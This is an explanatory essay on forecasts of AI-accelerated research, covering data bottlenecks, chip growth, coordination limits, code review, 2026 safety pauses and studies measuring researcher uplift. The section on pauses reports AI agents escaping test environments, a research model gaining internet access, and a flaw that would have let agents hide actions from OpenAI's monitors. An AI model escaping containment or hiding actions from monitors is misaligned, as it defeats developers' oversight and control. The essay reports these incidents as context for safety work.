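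Training on a bad task can waste more money than the task cost to make. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts at a task, with 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens. Those attempts cost $480, or $2,400 if the lab uses the task five times. Mechanize sells environments, so it has a reason to argue for expensive ones, but the calculation shows why companies can't simply train on huge numbers of cheap tasks.

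These are largely shortages of labour. People write the tasks, look for loopholes and judge the answers, so a forecaster who counts labour and this kind of data as separate limits may be counting the same people twice. If AI learns to do the work well, the supply of tasks will grow along with the supply of AI labour. But AI can't easily replace rare knowledge. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments that train models to resist malicious instructions. He told Transformer, in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, that this work takes experts in attacking AI systems, and that the number of top experts to hire is limited.

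### Results that take time

Hiring more people does little to speed up feedback that arrives only at the end of a long project. *Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* argues that AI 2027 overlooks this problem. According to the paper, AI 2027's superhuman coder would have to work reliably on projects lasting months, and suitable records of such projects may be scarce.

In Forethought's essay, Tom Davidson suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their work for four months, giving AI about 300 years of experience in that job. But no recording would be longer than four months, so none could link a decision to its result two years later. Companies may also refuse to share such records. Davidson says firms selling AI to businesses now promise never to train on their customers' data, though he expects exclusive deals to overcome much of the resistance.

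Some feedback doesn't exist until someone uses the product. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that a laboratory can't simulate how a market will respond, because the people in it haven't yet revealed what they want. Real feedback can also be slow, because a self-driving car can't safely crash millions of times to learn. Transformer contrasts the decades self-driving cars have taken with AlphaZero, the game-playing system that mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself.

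### Would this slow AI research itself?

In July 2026, Transformer set out the case that data would set the pace of AI progress. Tom Reed told the publication that AI research consists of many skills that people learn on the job, from choosing promising ideas to running enormous computer clusters and making chips. Much of that knowledge is in people's heads. Reed imagines every employee at the chip maker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work. In his scenario, it would take months to collect enough recordings, the first attempt to train on them would fail, and researchers would then have to learn how to use this kind of data. He thinks such delays could add up to several years.

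Chip-making is a poor example, because a software intelligence explosion needs no new chips. A laboratory is also unusually well placed to collect data on AI research, because it can watch its AI attempt real research, ask its staff what went wrong and test whether a new training method works. Reed's argument is much stronger for fields such as warfare or running a business. His essay is mainly about whether automated AI research would quickly produce AI that excels at everything else, and he could be right about that even if data barely slowed the research.

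Forethought published Davidson's answer to such arguments in September 2026. He concedes that data shortages might significantly delay the point when AI can do AI research. After that, he doesn't expect the *amount* of data to matter much, because better algorithms need less of it to reach the same capability and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

He does expect two other handicaps. Developers now improve their data partly by drawing on experts' knowledge, but once AI is better than the experts, it will have to construct better examples itself. It will also have less training data about its own inventions than about older ones. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs, but none would exist for a method that AI invented last week. AI could write that material, but that would take time and compute.

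Davidson argues that data problems slow every step by about the same factor. Suppose AI would otherwise need 4 months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make each step take 50% longer, the times become 6 months and 1.5 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

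### If the penalty grows

The argument works if the penalty is constant. Suppose each step would take q times as long as the one before if data were not a constraint, and the penalty from data grows by a factor of g at each step. Each step then takes q × g times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if q × g is below 1.

In Davidson's example q is 0.25, so the penalty would have to quadruple at every step to stop the acceleration. If r is 1.5 and experiments need less compute as algorithms improve, each doubling of efficiency takes 79% as long as the last, so the penalty would only have to grow by a little over 26% per doubling. The table gives the months each doubling would take if the initial penalty were 50%.

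| Doubling | No penalty | Constant penalty | Penalty factor grows 15% a step | Penalty factor grows 30% a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.19 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 1.25 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.14 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.04 | 1.70 |

Davidson expects a constant penalty because people will have written nothing about each new method. But the existing literature would probably go out of date gradually. The first methods that AI invents may still resemble the Transformer, while later ones may have little in common with anything people have written about. In that case the penalty would grow for a while and level off once human examples were useless. It could also shrink, as Davidson expects, if AI gets better at learning from few examples. One reader of his essay suspected that an explosion may not be possible until AI learns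 about as efficiently as people, because a researcher's judgement has to keep up with a changing field.

Fixed waiting times are a bigger problem for the argument. Suppose every step also needs one month of feedback that extra labour can't shorten. Davidson's steps would then take 5 months and 2 months instead of 4 and 1. If each later step would take a quarter as long as the last without the wait, the next two would take 1.25 and 1.06 months with it. The wait adds only 25% to the first step but makes the fourth 17 times as long. Acceleration fades as the pace approaches one step a month. That pace is still extremely fast, so a sceptic who expects ordinary progress would have to assume much longer waits.

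### How well AI can make its own data

The size of the penalty depends on synthetic (AI-generated) data, which works best where answers are easy to check. For example, AI can write and solve many mathematics problems, then train on the solutions that pass a check.

Mathematics is also where progress has been most dramatic. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that in 2024 a model could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. This is good evidence that models can go well beyond human examples in a field where answers can be checked, although it doesn't show how much of the progress came from synthetic data rather than extra compute or better methods.

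The evidence that synthetic data can replace human data is weaker for work without a clear right answer. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) argues that nobody can reliably verify synthetic data in open-ended fields, and that synthetic data lacks the variety of human language. Davidson agrees that purely synthetic data often works less well than a mixture that includes some human data, but he doesn't estimate how much worse. Generating synthetic data also takes compute, so a laboratory that replaces human data with it may have less compute for experiments. Transformer cites guesses that companies use around 20% of their compute to generate data.

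It is also unclear how far training on checkable tasks improves other work. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities. SWE-bench tests models on fixing bugs in real software. Reed cites a finding that the people who maintain that software would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept. This is a reason to distrust the scores, but the maintainers would accept the rest, so the graders do measure something useful.

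Davidson puts more weight on learning methods transferring between tasks than on trained skills doing so. A model trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method can train a model to play either game. He therefore expects automated researchers to find a method that learns from as little data as people do, and then apply it to other work.

They would have a long way to go. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Bigger models alone wouldn't close the gap. In the usual scaling law, with N for the number of parameters and D for the amount of data:

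error = floor + a/N^α + b/D^β

Even an infinitely large model would remove only the middle term. With the constants from the Chinchilla study, that cuts the data needed for a given error about tenfold, far too little to close a nearly millionfold gap. Reed doubts that a laboratory could recognise a much better learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Davidson would start with unfamiliar digital tasks, such as specialist accounting software and computer games, and add a few real-world ones. His plan is plausible, but success on software would be only indirect evidence about physical work or markets.

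Dwarkesh Patel, who had stressed how much expert data AI needs, thought earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but by November he expected it by 2030. His main reason is that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is already good at, because a laboratory can measure whether a new training recipe produces a better model. If so, AI research should suffer less from a lack of data than most other work. But testing a recipe requires training a model with it, which takes chips.

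## Checking chips, coordination, review and permission

Cunningham and colleagues cite 3.3-fold yearly growth in the stock of AI chips from 2023 to 2025, which means the stock doubles about every seven months. That is very fast for physical equipment, but at that rate the stock would still take almost six years to grow a thousandfold, which is the increase in research labour that many of the calculations so far assume.

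Researchers can get more out of existing chips by writing better software, but speeding up the supply of new chips is much harder for them. A data centre needs processors, memory and electricity together, so a shortage of any one can hold up the rest. Chip factories and power stations take years to complete, and much of that time is spent on construction.

Suppose AI designed a chip twice as powerful as today's that used the same materials and electricity, but manufacturers needed two years to start mass production. The laboratory would gain nothing from the design during those two years. The new chip would then spread quickly, because in a stock that grows 3.3-fold a year, 70% of the chips are less than a year old. After one year of production, total computing power would be 1.7 times what it would have been without the new design.

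The ceilings calculated earlier hold experiment compute fixed, so growth in the chip stock can also raise them. With a σ of 0.71 and equal weights, 3.3-fold growth in experiment compute would raise the ceiling from 5.7 to about 19 times today's pace within a year. But the ceiling would hardly rise if researchers need tests close in size to the largest training runs and those runs grow as fast as experiment compute.

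### More workers or faster workers

Even with enough chips, a laboratory may be unable to organise a huge number of researchers. Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, examines this problem in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He starts by contrasting making goods with finding ideas. A company that doubles everything it uses to make robots can make at least twice as many by repeating the same process, but two research teams that write the same paper achieve little more than one team would. Extra researchers help only if the laboratory can give them different tasks and combine their results.

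Trammell therefore proposes a limit on useful effort:

useful research effort = the smaller of (raw research inputs, the amount that current methods can coordinate)

He calls the methods "parallelization technology". One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that a single project can use more compute at once.

The research law allows progress to be arbitrarily fast with enough researchers, which Trammell finds implausible. Today's engineers could not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them joined, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Better tools could later allow a much faster redesign, so the limit on the speed of progress can rise over time.

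If AI supplied 900 times a laboratory's present research labour, the laboratory might be able to coordinate only 50 times its present labour. With equal weights, fixed experiment compute and a σ of 1, algorithms would then improve about 7 times as fast as today instead of 30. With a σ of 0.71, they would improve 3.5 times as fast instead of 4.8. Poor coordination reduces the speedup much less at the lower σ because a shortage of experiments would already have removed most of the gain. A forecaster who multiplies a penalty for scarce compute by a separate penalty for coordination would exaggerate the slowdown.

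Whether a software intelligence explosion can still happen depends on how fast coordination improves. If it improves at least as quickly as research inputs grow, the usual result holds. If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than the technology, Trammell expects a slower explosion. If it improves only enough to sustain steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate only once.

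This makes r less informative, because an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict an explosion, though an r below 1 would still count against one. Trammell believes laboratories have usually had too few research inputs to reach the limit. If so, past data can't show how fast the limit would rise either.

AI systems doing research may be much easier to coordinate than human researchers. A new copy can start with everything the others know, without years of training, and copies can share code and experiment logs. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied.

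Workers who think faster avoid much of this problem. For example, a ten-month project might include four months of work that people can divide among themselves, four months of thinking in which each step depends on the last, and a two-month training run. The table gives the time in months.

| | Divisible work | Thinking in sequence | Training run | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present staff | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
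| Ten times as many workers | 0.4 | 4 | 2 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Workers ten times as fast | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Unlimited workers | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited speed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The figures are invented and assume perfect coordination, so they overstate how well the larger teams would do. They show why forecasters should say whether "ten times the labour" means ten times as many workers or workers ten times as fast. Forethought's 900-fold scenario combined more workers with faster ones, which should help more than 900 copies working at human speed would.

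Neither kind of labour directly shortens the training run. Training adjusts a model in a long series of steps, each starting from the result of the last. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments at once, but Trammell points out that shortening each experiment requires technical advances such as faster chips. If every model had to finish a run as long as GPT-4.5's (probably 90 to 165 days) before it could help design the next, a laboratory could train only two to four generations a year.

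This wait does not limit all algorithmic progress, because researchers can make many improvements between large runs and most experiments are much shorter. A laboratory could also use some of its efficiency gains to shorten its runs, as Forethought suggests, but no amount of labour would eliminate the wait.

Trammell argues only about what could happen and doesn't estimate the coordination limit. He still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, and he says researchers have barely studied the question of parallel work. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. This would show when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work. However, a small, well-defined problem would probably be easier to divide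 than frontier research, so the result might be too optimistic.

### Review and release

Software companies already face a milder version of the problem, because their developers now write code faster than colleagues can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a medium-sized company that sells software to businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally check before merging.

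Of the 802 developers in the records, 564 were active in at least three months. On average, these developers opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of the increase may have had causes other than AI. The main estimate by He and colleagues, which compares developers who had adopted AI with coworkers in the same month, is a 1.46-fold gain from AI.

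Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and kept rising with use. He and colleagues found that the median pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that people had not simply split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the increase.

The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Two methods compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI. They estimated average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods attribute too much of the rise in early 2026 to other causes.

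Reviewers had trouble keeping up as the company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, which left each reviewer with about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same developer.

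Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, which is some evidence that lighter review didn't cause a sudden drop in quality. This measure wouldn't reveal defects that take longer to appear. But the company found a way around the shortage of reviewers, so the old rate of human review was not a fixed limit on its output.

He and colleagues consider their estimates an upper bound for typical companies, because this one was keen on AI and didn't limit spending on it. But AI laboratories could gain more. Their staff can often use new models before anyone else, and much of their research code is new. This company's output rose by 44% in code collections started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a result too uncertain to distinguish from zero. One laboratory, Anthropic, has reported eight times as much code per engineer.

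The difficulty with review probably carries over to research code better than the size of the gain does, though not to all such code. A researcher can run a small experiment with unreviewed code and throw it away afterwards, but a mistake in the code for a large training run could waste months of computation. A subtle bug in an experiment could also mislead the whole team. Checking for such errors is part of research labour, so AI could both cause a shortage of that labour and, if it can check reliably, relieve it.

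In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured what happens between writing code and releasing software. They combined public records from GitHub, where developers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on the use of AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Their data cover more than 100,000 developers and three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone. The table gives the combined effect of all three.

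| What developers produced | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes (commits) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The often-cited 180% increase in coding activity refers to commits, while releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with the elasticity formula that forecasters use for labour and compute, applying it to AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next. They estimate an elasticity (σ) of 0.25. With equal weights and fixed human effort, even unlimited AI output at one stage would raise output at the next by only 26%. Actual gains in pull requests were much larger, partly because AI agents also help with later stages.

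This 0.25 describes production in which people still do the reviewing and releasing. It is evidence about the present, when AI writes much of the code but people still make many of the decisions. It isn't evidence about a laboratory in which AI also does the reviewing and releasing, so using it as the σ between research labour and experiment compute would be a mistake.

The number of releases is also a poor measure of progress in AI research, because a major new version and a minor correction count equally. Developers who put twice as much into each release would appear to have gained nothing. Demirer and colleagues did not cover software that companies use internally, which includes nearly all of a laboratory's research code. They also found more new apps in most of the four app stores they examined, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. That may reflect how many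 apps people want, which hardly limits a laboratory trying to train a better model. The finding most likely to apply to AI research is that a large gain in code produces a smaller gain in finished work when people still have to do the remaining steps.

### Permission to continue

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work they had the staff and chips to do, because they wanted stronger safeguards first. OpenAI acted after some of its AI agents escaped their test environments. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

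OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that both resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. A few days before training resumed, the company halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns its own researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

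In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. The delay did not follow a particular incident. He wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what people intend. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

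| Company | Work it held back | Length | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | 2 weeks in summer | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days from September | Resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | Delayed until January or later |

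OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, or about 7% of a year. Anthropic's six-week pause is nearly 12%. Those would be the shares of a year's progress lost if all research had stopped, but OpenAI stated that some work continued during its summer pause. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research also continued, and that Amodei expects it to make up for some of the delay but by no means all. He may extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January.

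The length of a pause also doesn't include burdens that continue after it ends. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from moving work into more secure systems, and in August many tasks involving its Astra models were still waiting to be moved. Monitoring for dangerous behaviour takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, so the same chips can do about a sixth less of that inference. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

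Some of these delays would matter more if research sped up. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. If each generation of models takes six months to develop, the wait adds about 8% to the cycle. If AI shortened development to two weeks, the same wait would double the length of the cycle. A company that kept the rule could complete at most 26 of these cycles a year, no matter how fast its researchers and chips were.

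Extra research labour can shorten a pause if researchers can build the missing safeguards. Before resuming training in October, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The agents found unknown flaws, which the company then fixed. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, but people still have to judge whether that work is good enough. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed the flaws affecting its safeguards in live use, but they had not checked the fixes.

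A pause at one company slows the field less than it slows that company. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A competitor that kept working could therefore soon take the lead, which discourages long voluntary pauses. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether and wants laws that would bind every American developer. Without such laws, each company can end its pause whenever it chooses, so the pauses of 2026 are weak evidence of how long anyone would hold back a system that offered a much larger lead.

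## Measuring how much faster AI makes researchers

Forecasters who calculate what four or a thousand times as much research labour would achieve also need to know how much AI adds to that labour now. The most reliable way to measure this is a randomised trial, in which participants may use AI only on tasks selected at random. Easy and hard tasks then end up both with and without AI by chance, so a large difference in completion time is probably due to AI.

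### Trials with and without AI

In an early trial reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked software developers to write a simple web server. Those who had GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished 55.8% faster. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) objected that this task was unlike most software work and probably resembled much of the AI's training data.

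In one trial, METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to fix bugs and add features in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers listed their tasks in advance and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because the list was already fixed, developers could not appear faster by splitting work into smaller pieces or writing longer code.

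The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the Cursor code editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

The developers judged fairly well which tasks would take longer than others, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel faster. They also knew their projects very well, so AI could help them less. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

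The slowdown is weak evidence about current models, or about researchers who write new code for each experiment. The gap between felt and measured speed is still important. The developers felt that AI cut their time by 20%, which would have made them 1.25 times as fast, but their measured time rose by 19%, which made them 0.84 times as fast. They therefore overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

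METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. In the table, a speed of 1 means that AI made no difference.

| | Change in time with AI (95% interval for measured results) | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast, first trial | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast, first trial | −38% | 1.61 |
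| Developers' own forecast, first trial | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards, first trial | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured, first trial | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84 |
| Measured, second trial, returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22 |
| Measured, second trial, new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04 |

Both results from the second trial are consistent with AI having no effect. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, because the people and tasks that benefited most were often missing from the data. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of the developers METR surveyed, 30–50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI.

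A simple example shows how large this bias can be. A developer has ten tasks, and eight of them take two hours each with or without AI. The other two take 20 hours each by hand but two hours with AI. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, so AI makes her 2.8 times as fast. If she withholds the two long tasks, the trial finds no effect at all. (The figure of 2.8 would exaggerate the value of AI if she would never have spent 20 hours on either task.)

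METR thinks the problem affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. Cutting the pay to $50 an hour probably also put some people off. But the missing developers were probably the keenest users of AI, and staff at an AI laboratory may be more like them than like the developers who stayed.

The recorded times were also less reliable than before. Developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers mostly gave up on the longest of these tasks, the remaining data would make working without AI look faster than it is.

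METR has proposed several ways to improve the design. Shorter trials with better pay might persuade more people to work without AI for a while. Giving everyone the same tasks would prevent them from withholding any, but such tasks can be as artificial as the one in the Copilot trial. METR could also assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or on none, but heavy users would then be even less willing to join.

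### Asking people directly

Surveys can cover all of a person's work, and nobody has to give up AI to answer one. But they rely on the same kind of judgement that misled the developers in the first trial.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much AI increased the value of their work. One version was how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to hire to replace them. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Two of the questions should have produced nearly the same answer but did not, so the wording affected the answers.

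Respondents recalled a gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025, estimated 2 times for March 2026 and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the speedup that developers in the first trial believed they had at around that time, when AI was slowing them down. The two groups did different work, but the similarity shows that self-reports can agree and still be wrong.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to do so. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. It could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

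Anthropic has surveyed its own staff several times. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and held 53 interviews, according to *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025). The engineers said they were getting more done but could fully delegate no more than 20% of their tasks.

The company later reported smaller surveys in its system cards, documents about a model's abilities and risks. According to a report relayed in *wunan's shortform*, heavy users in one survey reported a median gain of twofold and a mean of more than threefold. A few very high answers can raise the mean that far above the median, and heavy users are not typical staff. METR notes that the surveys in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents.

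The fourfold figure comes from a larger poll in March 2026, when Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams about Mythos Preview. They estimated how much more they produced than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording should exclude much of the low-value work that people do only because AI makes it quick. Anthropic still expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

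In May 2026, METR criticised a different staff survey, which Anthropic had used in its February 2026 Risk Report to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. In this case, a poor survey could have made AI look less useful than it was. METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

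Anthropic privately shared the survey questions with METR, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Outsiders had less information about the later fourfold figure. Redwood Research complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the poll or how much it believed the result.

### What a true fourfold gain would mean

Redwood Research judged the fourfold figure partly by working out its consequences. Its rough formula for overall AI progress, with experiment compute unchanged, is:

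pace of AI progress = 2/3 × (researcher uplift)^0.55 + 1/3

Redwood Research estimated that a fourfold uplift would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, holding fixed the third of progress that comes from larger training runs. If it had believed the uplift was that large, its median forecast for AI that fully automates coding would have moved from about four years away to about 1.3 years, mostly because it would have concluded that AI was already much more capable than it had thought.

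Its own guess was an uplift of about 1.55, which makes AI progress only 18% faster. It also predicted that Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about the question would put the uplift closer to 1.5 than to 4.

The formula is also hard to reconcile with one of Anthropic's statements. The company claimed that doubling the pace of progress would require roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. If the observed uplift was really fourfold, the required uplift would be fortyfold. Under the formula, a fortyfold uplift would make progress more than five times as fast, and an uplift of only about 5.3 would be enough to double the pace. Either Anthropic uses a very different model, or its staff's answers don't measure uplift as Redwood Research defines it.

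The exponent of 0.55 is a guess. Redwood Research also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with those values a fourfold uplift makes progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast. The calculation shows why the size of the uplift matters so much, but it isn't evidence that the staff were wrong, because someone who already expected very fast progress would find a fourfold uplift much less surprising.

### Counting what people produce

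Records of finished work don't depend on anyone's memory, but estimating uplift from them takes more assumptions. METR collected 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff who had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. To work out the time saved, it had an AI model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful work by hand.

METR used an AI model to estimate how long people's work would have taken without AI, and the answers ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long, depending on the person. The person with the highest figure ran more than two agents at once on average. METR treats these numbers as loose upper limits on the productivity gain from AI. When it compared the model's estimates with 34 human ones, they typically differed by a factor of two to three, and most of the model's were higher. In a small sample of one person's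 work, about 47% of the estimated time by hand was for tasks they wouldn't have done without AI.

Kwa started from a simpler record, the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merge into the company's shared code. Anthropic reports that this amount stayed flat per engineer from 2021 to 2024 and had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. Kwa gives code and all other work equal weights. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, the formula is:

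researcher uplift = (growth in code)^0.5 × (growth in other work)^0.5

If code grows eightfold and other work stays the same, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8. Here σ measures how easily code and other work can replace each other within a researcher's job, so it can differ from the σ between research labour and experiment compute.

Kwa found that an eightfold rise in code implies nearly the same uplift for a wide range of σ, provided that researchers divide their time sensibly:

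| σ between code and other work | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.1 |

When code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers respond to faster coding by spending more time on everything else. They can produce eight times as much code in the little time left for coding only if AI has made coding extremely fast. When code easily replaces other work, they spend most of the day coding, so a much smaller hourly gain produces the same increase. These effects nearly cancel out when code output has grown about eightfold, but would cancel less closely for a much larger or smaller increase.

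At a σ of zero, research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If other work took half of a researcher's time and coding then became instant, she could do twice as much other work and would need only twice as much code. Kwa therefore argues that an eightfold rise in code rules out a σ of zero. He thinks σ is at least 0.5, because a lower value would mean that coding had become more than 23 times as fast and took up less than 17% of researchers' time.

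That argument fails if people write code they don't need. Other work could be a strict limit even as staff use AI to build tools that are fun to make but don't help their research. Merged code could then rise eightfold while useful code at most doubled.

The estimate of 2.8 also assumes that an average line of code is as valuable as it was before 2025. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In METR's first trial, ten developers wrote roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Dividing by Kwa's central figure of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to 2.1. If half of the remaining code were worthless, the uplift would be about 1.5.

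AI may also speed up unimportant code more than important code. Adjusting for this alone lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7, and adjusting for longer code as well lowers it to about 2. But he doubts that longer code explains most of the increase. In late 2025, AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code, but output per person was only 2.5 times the old level. It rose to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that.

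The estimate could also be too low, since it assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI made other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central guess for coding agents alone is about 2.5, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The eightfold increase in code is good evidence that Anthropic's researchers are more productive, but it isn't enough to tell whether they are closer to 1.5 or 3 times as productive.

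### The limit set by work that stays slow

The twofold limit in Kwa's calculation is an example of a general rule known as Amdahl's law. Suppose a share *a* of the necessary work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (a/s + 1 − a)

As *s* grows without limit, a/s shrinks to zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − a).

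| Share of necessary work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share becomes 10 times as fast | Maximum overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

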